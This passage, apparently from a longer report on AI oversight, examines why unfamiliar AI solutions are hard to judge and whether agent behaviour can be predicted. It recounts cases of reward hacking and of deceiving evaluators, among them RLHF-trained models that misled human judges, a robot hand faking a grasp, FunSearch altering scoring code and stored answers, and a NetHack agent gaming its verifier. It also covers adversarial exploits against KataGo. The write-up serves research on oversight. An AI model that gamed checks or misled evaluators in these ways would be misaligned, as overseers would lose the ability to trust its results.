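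When people start to use a technique elsewhere, as Go players did with the fifth-line shoulder hit, that is one sign that it has changed how they work. Xie describes an early case, which began with a lemma that helped to prove a limit on three-layer circuits in one of OpenAI's manuscripts. Xie combined the lemma with known techniques to obtain a limit for circuits of every fixed depth of three or more.

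## Why unfamiliar solutions are harder to judge

Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, yet the code in its proof was neither of the two she would have expected. An overseer often knows less about a task than she did, and may have minutes to decide whether to accept a solution. The argument that unfamiliar solutions are harder to judge has four premises:

1. Overseers judge solutions partly by signs they have learned from familiar ones.
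2. A transformational solution, which becomes possible only when the rules of a space change, lacks those signs or shows them misleadingly.
3. Overseers therefore make more errors in both directions, rejecting good solutions and accepting bad ones.
4. When a search optimises for a judge's approval, it selects the bad solutions that the judge accepts.

The evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

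### Signs of a good solution

Every year, people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician who receives such a proof from a stranger can reasonably expect an error before reading it.

Programmers also use shortcuts when they check code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether programs were correct. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In the main study, evaluators often began by looking for code that might fail on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. These habits are sensible because they catch the mistakes programmers usually make.

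People rely on such signs only when they are short of time. The evaluators had ten minutes for each program, and with a whole day they could have worked through its logic. The first premise is therefore a claim about how much time checking takes. An overseer can depend less on signs by spending longer on each solution, but this takes a lot of time when an agent produces thousands of them.

The signs experts use to judge a solution can mislead them when the solution is unfamiliar. Poker experts ignored huge bets because they associated them with weak players, and Go commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. These experts were judging the methods. The results were easier to judge, because anyone could count Libratus's winnings or see who had won the Go game.

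This is the main weakness of the second premise. When people change how they solve a problem, they often still judge success the same way. Chemists, for example, kept asking whether a theory of benzene explained the data. Unfamiliar solutions can also have familiar parts. The physicists in Lausanne had never seen the tokamak controller's strategy, but they knew how the coils would affect the machine. The premise is therefore most plausible when an overseer has to judge a solution by how it works because the result is hidden, delayed or too dangerous to wait for.

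### Two kinds of error

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 candidate solutions to a judge, of which 100 are good. If the solutions are familiar, the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. If they are unfamiliar, the judge accepts 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones.

| Solutions | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of acceptances that are good |
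|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90 / 135 = 67% |
| Unfamiliar | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60 / 240 = 25% |

Most of the damage comes from the bad solutions, because there are nine times as many of them. The judge loses 30 good solutions but accepts 135 more bad ones. If half the candidates had been good, 75 per cent of the accepted solutions would have been good at the same error rates. A wide search usually produces far more bad candidates than good ones, so even a modest rise in the rate of false acceptances can leave more bad solutions than good ones among those accepted.

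A judge who knows that a solution is unfamiliar can be stricter, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections need not both increase. Given 100 good solutions and 900 bad ones, a judge who accepted only 20 per cent of the good and 2 per cent of the bad would accept 20 good solutions and 18 bad ones. About 53 per cent of the accepted solutions would be good, but the judge would have rejected the other 80 good ones. Being stricter reduces wrong acceptances by increasing wrong rejections, without making the judge any better at telling good solutions from bad.

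All these rates are invented. The poker and Go cases show that experts can misjudge good solutions, but nobody counted how many good solutions experts rejected or how many bad ones they accepted.

### The robot hand

There is better evidence that optimising for approval produces bad solutions that people accept. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a written reward. A person watched pairs of short clips of the agent and chose the better one in each pair. The system inferred a reward from these choices and trained the agent on it. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and could teach it complex new behaviours with about an hour of their time.

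Dharna and colleagues recount a task in which an agent had to grasp an object with a robot hand. The person judging the attempts saw the scene from only one angle. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which made the hand appear to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The robot hand fooled evaluators because its behaviour looked familiar. They knew what a grasp looks like, and the agent learned to produce that appearance without grasping. The case therefore supports the premises about learned signs and optimisation, but it provides little evidence about solutions that look strange.

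A small change to the earlier example shows how optimisation makes a judge's errors worse. Suppose that 100 of the 900 bad solutions are convincing, and that the judge accepts 90 per cent of those. The judge accepts 11.25 per cent of the other 800, so the total is still 180 bad acceptances. The 100 good solutions have a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, as before. If each round of the search copies candidates in proportion to how often the judge accepts them, then the number of convincing bad solutions for each good one grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 every round. They start out equal in number. After ten rounds, the ratio is

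(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58

The judge's standards have not changed, but now only about 1 per cent of the accepted solutions are good. The average rate of false acceptance, 20 per cent at the start, did not indicate that this would happen, because the result depended on how often the judge accepted the most convincing bad solutions. If the judge had accepted good solutions more often than the most convincing bad ones, the same process would have favoured good solutions.

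### Human evaluators after training on human feedback

Wen and colleagues measured this effect on people. They tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew out of work by Christiano and colleagues, makes a language model better at a task or only better at seeming right.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers got the right answers to the questions from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and they checked each program against an average of 34 tests.

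The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards. One came from a model trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a model of which chatbot replies people prefer in general. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated what their evaluators did. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

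Then 35 experienced readers judged answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students who knew Python judged programs. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
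| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, the evaluators' error rate reached 58.5 per cent on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

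The trained models invented more plausible-sounding evidence, including statistics, and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the earlier versions sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Some faulty programs passed all of these tests, including one that passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

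The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

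The study used only small models, with 7 billion parameters, and short time limits. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or test any feedback beyond a verdict of right or wrong. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because rewarding a model for passing two simple tests encourages it to write programs that pass simple tests. The question-answering results are stronger evidence because those rewards came from human judgements.

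The study suggests that overseers can be misled even if they stay out of training and judge only the final solutions. Its evaluators took no part in training, but the reward shared their weaknesses, so a model that learned to satisfy the reward also misled them. An automatic detection method did little better than guessing here, although it had been almost perfect at spotting the output of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

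Like the robot hand, though, these models misled people by making wrong answers look more like right ones. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and others, 2024), a project described by Dharna and colleagues, comes closer to showing the effect of unfamiliarity. It searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe replies, and a second model scored how likely each reply was to be unsafe. The search drifted towards prompts so unlike anything in the scoring model's training that the scoring model began to label safe replies as unsafe, and the archive of saved prompts filled up with ones that did not work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares replies with each other, which proved harder to fool.

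In this case, the search found unfamiliar inputs on which the judge was unreliable. But the judge was a program, and people may respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. A person can at least notice that something looks odd and decline to judge it.

### Checking can be easier than understanding

Boden predicted in *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998) that evaluating new ideas would be harder to automate than generating them. The robot hand and Rainbow Teaming fit that prediction. The best evidence against it is mathematics, where a computer can often check a solution that nobody understands.

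A cap set, for example, is a set of points with no three in a line, so a program can verify one just by checking every group of three. A set of 500 points has about 20.7 million such groups, which a computer can test in seconds. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a program found the set, and however odd the method was. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of problems that are hard to solve but have answers a fixed program can check.

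Proofs are harder to check than sets of points because most of them are written for people and leave out steps. A *formal proof* spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics, so that a computer can check it. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems began to write formal proofs on a large scale, and an Anthropic system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

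### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has a real part of 1/2, apart from a well-understood series called the trivial zeros. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for a related family of functions. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof followed months of work during which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one page a minute,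 eight hours a day, would take about 17 months.

The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
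- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check matters because a checker is a program and can have bugs. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers that people ran on Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. People also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

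Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems rely on and found no errors.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, stated in the same way. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it the next day after a five-hour run. Sernau's team also published a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines.

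The proof that Alpöge released is a serious problem for the argument that unfamiliar solutions are harder to judge, because people found it easier to judge than a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It was 17 million lines of code that nobody could read, but within a day the experts had full confidence in it. On the day Alpöge released the code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

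### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the statement means what they think it does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

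aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. No harm follows, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, since an agent could then prove it and the checker would accept the proof.

Some statements are hard to inspect. Another AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the system managed to prove it.

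The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to judge because people had fixed what would count as success before the agent found it, in a form that other mathematicians had time to examine. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge released the proof.

Readers can also misunderstand what someone has checked. OpenAI's release in October included Lean code for about 290 papers. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Another OpenAI result, about the equations of fluid flow, came with both a written and a formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs do not correspond, so readers cannot use the formal check to judge whether the written argument works.

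Explaining the Riemann proof is also still a job for people, though they use AI to help. Explaining a formal proof is evidently harder than shortening it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory but does not prove any of them outright.

How much this matters depends on how people want to use the proof. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem at once, for example to settle results that had assumed the hypothesis, but somebody has to understand the proof's ideas to apply them to a different problem. The checkers do not assess whether those ideas are interesting or useful, which Boden included in value. Her prediction therefore fails for correctness in mathematics, but not yet for evaluation as a whole.

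### When the verifier checks the wrong thing

Proof checkers are unusually strict verifiers. Most others accept any solution that passes a test the designers hoped would capture their goal, and a search can find solutions that pass the test without meeting the goal. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier "a critical component" of their work with AlphaEvolve, which sometimes exploited loopholes in the verifier.

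A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem asks for a function that never falls below zero between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is exactly zero at each of those points and negative everywhere between them. It passes all eleven tests and fails at almost every other point. A mathematician would be unlikely to submit it by accident, but a search that gains from low values between the test points has a reason to find something like it.

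FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, exploited the scoring code as well as gaps in the mathematics. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some of its programs altered the inputs or variables that the scoring code used. Others returned complex numbers where the code expected real numbers. In some tasks, the developers compared a program's output with a stored correct answer, and FunSearch found that answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

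A verifier can also accept something that only looks like the goal. Klissarov and others (2024) trained an agent in the video game NetHack to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. The verifier checked whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent passed this check in 40 per cent of its attempts, which surprised the researchers. It had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then kept changing their appearance at random, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this trick.

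These cases limit the objection that checking can be easier than understanding, but they do not refute it. With a verifier, the overseer only has to judge whether the test captures the goal, rather than judge each strange solution. That is often easier, because the overseer can think about it in advance and in familiar terms. But one mistake in the test can affect every solution the search produces. For example, an evolved circuit can get a nearly perfect score by amplifying a laboratory's stray radio waves. The Riemann proof was unusually safe from this kind of error because the goal was a single precise statement and several independent programs checked the proof.

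### Solutions that people can read

A search can also make its solutions easier to judge by producing them in a form people can study. FunSearch, for example, wrote a short program that gave every point in the grid a priority, rather than outputting a cap set directly. The researchers used these priorities to build a set, which another program then checked.

When the researchers read some of the best programs, they noticed that the code used a position i only through its remainder after division by 4. For example, it treated positions 1, 5 and 9 alike. It therefore gave the same priority to points that differed only by a rotation of the coordinates within such a group. The researchers confirmed that the sets built from these priorities had the same symmetry, then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. This made the search space much smaller, and FunSearch soon found much larger sets, which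 led to the record improvement in the cap set bound.

The verifier had already confirmed that the earlier sets were valid. People who read the programs also found an idea that improved the next search. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, said of FunSearch's solutions, "When I study them, I learn something." He would have learned much less from a bare list of points, even though it would have passed the same check.

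Georgiev and colleagues had a similar choice with AlphaEvolve. It can evolve search procedures that are hard to interpret, or it can write one program that has to solve a problem at every size. The second mode is harder, but it encourages AlphaEvolve to find a general pattern and is more useful for understanding. For the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points containing a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. A second AI system proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean.

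Readability is not always evidence of quality. A model trained on human approval could learn to write clear code with a persuasive but false explanation, just as the question-answering models learned to write persuasive arguments. FunSearch scored programs by the size of the valid sets they produced, not by how sensible they looked, so its developers had less reason to distrust a pattern they could read in the code.

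### Which tasks are hard to judge

Unfamiliar solutions are no harder to judge when the task has an exact goal that a program can check completely. An unfamiliar cap set or proof is as easy to verify as a familiar one of the same size. Unfamiliarity also matters less when people can safely wait for a result that is hard to fake, as in Go, although they may misjudge the solution until then.

The concern about unfamiliar solutions is much stronger where the goal includes limits that nobody has written down, or where a mistake would be noticed only after it had done damage. If the tokamak controller had worn out a part that nobody monitored, it would still have seemed successful because it held the plasma steady. Large computer programs raise the same difficulty. Tests can show that a program gives the right output on certain inputs, but someone still has to judge what it will do on the rest,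 and they have fewer clues when the design is unfamiliar.

The best evidence, from the robot hand and the study by Wen and colleagues, shows that training for approval can lead people to accept bad solutions, even ones that look entirely familiar. The evidence that unfamiliarity has a separate effect on human judges is mostly stories about experts. To measure that effect, researchers could give evaluators correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, some using familiar methods and some unfamiliar, all from a search that was never trained for approval. If evaluators made more errors on the unfamiliar solutions, training for approval could not explain the difference.

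## Can an overseer anticipate what an agent will find?

An overseer who could foresee an agent's solutions would have fewer strange ones to judge, because it would be possible to rule out the bad ones before training. Whether anyone can do this depends on what they try to predict. Before the DeepMind team trained its tokamak controller, someone might have tried to predict any of four things:

- the exact solution, meaning the 19 voltages the controller would choose at each step
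- the kind of solution, such as one that used coils for an unusual purpose
- whether the controller would succeed in holding the plasma
- what else would follow, such as strain on the machine

A useful prediction would have been about the strain, or about a kind of solution likely to cause it. Nobody needed to know the voltages in advance, and the team already hoped for success. Disputes over whether AI is predictable often confuse these kinds of prediction, so people draw conclusions about safety from arguments about whether exact moves can be predicted.

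### Why a weaker player cannot predict every move

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor told him that nobody could write one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the same idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. *Vingean unpredictability* is this inability to predict exactly what a more capable agent will do.

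The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the idea into a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues in four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is, so the supposition is false.

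The argument holds only if the supposition covers every decision. A club player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. But someone who predicts each of a stronger player's moves with 95 per cent accuracy will get all 40 moves of a game right only about 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and the two moves they miss on average could be the ones that win. So someone can predict most of a better player's moves and still lose badly. Yampolskiy accepts this. He claims only that no one can predict such a system "precisely and consistently", and allows that statistical prediction could beat chance.

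Statistical prediction doesn't seem to require a more capable predictor, either. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how another language model will behave, including how consistently it will answer when run again. On one small target model, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual behaviour. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same material without special training, reached only 0.22 and 0.27, at a much higher cost. The target had only two billion parameters, so this doesn't directly test Vinge's case of a superior agent, but it suggests that practice at predicting can matter more than general ability.

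The second step of the proof, from predicting decisions to making them, is sound, but there is more than one way to predict. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's every move, very slowly, by working through its calculations on paper. According to the entry, programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". The proof limits unaided prediction, but overseers usually have machine aid. They can run a copy of the agent from the same position and see what it does, without being any good at chess. Whether that makes them "as smart as" the program, as the third step requires, depends on how the phrase is defined.

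The argument's last step limits its conclusion to systems smarter than any person, and few of the agents in the documented cases were. The argument also fails in small, closed domains. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a more capable player has no better strategy to find. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the predictor. The CoastRunners agent fits this rule poorly because it had no concept of a race and still surprised the researchers who trained it.

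### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they grew more confident that it would succeed as it got stronger. Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how odd this is. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the opponent expects to do far better against RandomBlue.

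An unexpected move from Deep Blue should make its opponent less confident of winning, because the program has probably found something better than the move the opponent expected. The same move from RandomBlue should make the opponent more confident, because it is probably as bad as it looks.

An overseer can reason in the same way about an agent and its reward. When a capable agent does something unexpected, that is some evidence that the agent has found a better way to score, but it is evidence of a better solution only if the reward captures what the designers wanted. Someone very confident in the CoastRunners agent could have correctly predicted a high score before training without knowing whether the boat would finish the race. Predicting a high score therefore helps least when the reward leaves something out, which is the case overseers worry about.

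### Solutions that people would not think of

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can win by methods that people could not invent and would not recognise as successful even if they saw them beforehand. It illustrates the difference with ways to cool a house. Someone in the eleventh century might not have thought of running cold river water over the surfaces of a room, but would have understood the idea on hearing it. They would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lacked the facts needed to see why it would work.

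The example depends on showing an eleventh-century householder only the sketch of an air conditioner. The same person could have felt the cold air from a working one. Strong uncontainability is therefore a problem mainly for an overseer who has to approve a plan before anyone carries it out.

Most documented surprises are of the weaker kind. The physicists in Lausanne had not imagined how the controller would use the coils, but they understood the danger when they saw it. Melvin's ten-dimensional state was closer to the air conditioner, because Krenn, who had assumed a limit of nine dimensions, needed several days to understand it.

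An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than people, if it searches where they do not look. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. The evolutionary search that produced a radio instead of an oscillator used no knowledge of electronics. It tried circuits that no engineer would have built, and kept one that used signals from nearby computers. People cannot remove Vinge's kind of unpredictability by making themselves smarter than a superior agent, but they can sometimes reduce this kind by looking in the neglected places, or having another program look there.

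The radio also shows why it is hard to be sure that a domain is closed. As specified, the task involved only transistors and switches. Arbital makes the same point about noughts and crosses, which is a tiny game only if the player cannot affect anything outside the board. When people know a domain's limits, they can rule out some solutions even for a very capable agent. Yampolskiy quotes the example of chemistry, which people understand well enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

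### What the theory of computation rules out

Yampolskiy also cites two general results about programs. Under one of them, Rice's theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program anyone could write, whether it will ever give an unsafe command.

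An overseer needs an answer about one program, and Rice's theorem allows that even though it rules out a general procedure that decides such questions for all programs. For example, two of the proof checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis come with proofs of their own reliability. A safety check can also return "don't know" and reject every program it cannot prove safe. Many practical questions also cover only a limited period. Engineers can find out whether a tokamak controller exceeds a current limit during one simulated second by running the simulation for 10,000 steps and checking the current.

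Stephen Wolfram calls some complex programs *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Prediction therefore takes a lot of computation, but an overseer can still run the program somewhere safe before using it. The more serious difficulty is that the safe setting may differ from the real one. Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the imitation from shooting fireballs. This trick would fail in the real game, but an overseer who tested the agent only in the imitation would have expected it to work.

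Irreducibility also applies to details more than to general patterns. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable when described more coarsely, much as a forecaster can predict a storm without following each molecule of air. An overseer usually wants a coarse answer, such as whether a controller will strain the machine, but someone has to include strain in the description. Neither result from the theory of computation shows how likely people are to do that, so the practical question requires looking at past cases.

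### A stronger search in NetHack

The agent that found the Oracle in NetHack by hallucinating it is the clearest case of a better search exposing an old flaw. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) wanted to give an agent common sense about the game. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of NetHack's short on-screen messages, such as "The door opens", and asked which was better. They trained a second model on these preferences to produce a reward. They then trained the agent on the sum of this reward and the task's own reward, 50 points for reaching the Oracle.

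No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Neither an agent trained on the task's reward alone nor one with a standard exploration bonus ever found the exploit. The exploit took skill, because the agent had to survive for thousands of turns before it met a yellow mould, and later had to stay close to another monster without attacking it. The learned reward encouraged survival, which seems to be why the agent could find the exploit.

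The fact that earlier agents had not cheated was therefore weak evidence that the task was sound. The success rate was also misleading, because it looked like a breakthrough until the researchers inspected the agent's behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues report a rate of about 30 per cent, while Dharna and colleagues give 40 per cent in their retelling.

An overseer who had examined the verifier might have predicted this kind of exploit, since it checked only the symbol next to the agent. Predicting whether the agent would use the exploit was harder. Klissarov and colleagues repeated the experiment with instructions to Llama 2 that were worded differently but had a very similar meaning. The new agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Both solutions could satisfy the same verifier, and a seemingly minor change in wording determined which one the training produced.

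Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from the game Minecraft. OpenAI trained agents that had first learned from online videos of people playing. A glitch in the game could make a tool appear in the player's inventory without the player crafting it, and the reward counted the tool anyway. An agent that started from a general model of human play learned to exploit the glitch, but one that started from a model specialised in the first few minutes of the game did not. Predicting the behaviour therefore required knowing both the flaw in the reward and what the agent could already do.

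### Abrupt changes with capability

If exploits depend on capability, an overseer might hope to predict them by watching how behaviour changes from weaker agents to stronger ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a faulty reward and also measured a "true" reward that the training did not use. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

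In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and came with a different kind of behaviour.

One of the abrupt changes occurred where cars join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and letting one more car join slows everyone to 27. The average speed of the 21 cars is

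27 if the car joins

(20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6 if it stops and waits

Small networks learned to merge the car into traffic with a slight slowdown. Larger ones learned to stop the car, which scores better even though its passengers never reach their destination. Anyone who extended the trend from the small networks would have expected larger ones to merge more smoothly.

Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking. Their evidence supports this, but it is less informative about how often stronger agents go wrong, because they deliberately chose faulty rewards and four of the nine did no harm. Some of the harm is debatable. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly only because the true reward included the political damage of acting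 before people could see the danger.

Even researchers studying reward hacking encountered an exploit they had not planned. In the video game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some used a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how far each policy's choices differed from those of a trusted one. A perfect detector would always score a bad policy higher than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. Their detectors did so 45 to 89 per cent of the time, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but they fit a general problem with distance measures, which show that a policy is different but not whether it is worse.

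Changes during a single training run are often less sudden. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified 67 per cent of cases as gradual, 24 per cent as sudden and 9 per cent as intermittent. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned from scores on a list of criteria. Their exploitation of flaws also grew gradually, though it started at very different times for different flaws. These findings are compatible with the earlier result, because an overseer can see a slow change within one run and still have had no warning of it from an earlier, smaller agent.

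### Strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022 the Go program KataGo played far better than any human, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years. As far as anyone knows, nobody had noticed a serious weakness in it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found one by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not change during training, and the adversary learned only from its own moves in their games. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

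The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

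| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 positions, already superhuman | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it predicted KataGo, a superhuman player, well enough to win because it could query a copy. Its predictions were inexact, since its search treated KataGo as if it played without looking ahead. This result is evidence against reading Vinge's argument as a general rule.

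People could learn the strategy as well. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional practically unbeatable. The ring strategy was therefore uncontainable only in the weak sense, because although nobody had thought of it, an expert could understand and use it once a search had found it.

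Later work distinguishes between predicting the exact exploit an agent will find and predicting what kind it will be. After the first results appeared, KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which was searching 65,536 positions a move. The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at 512 positions a move.

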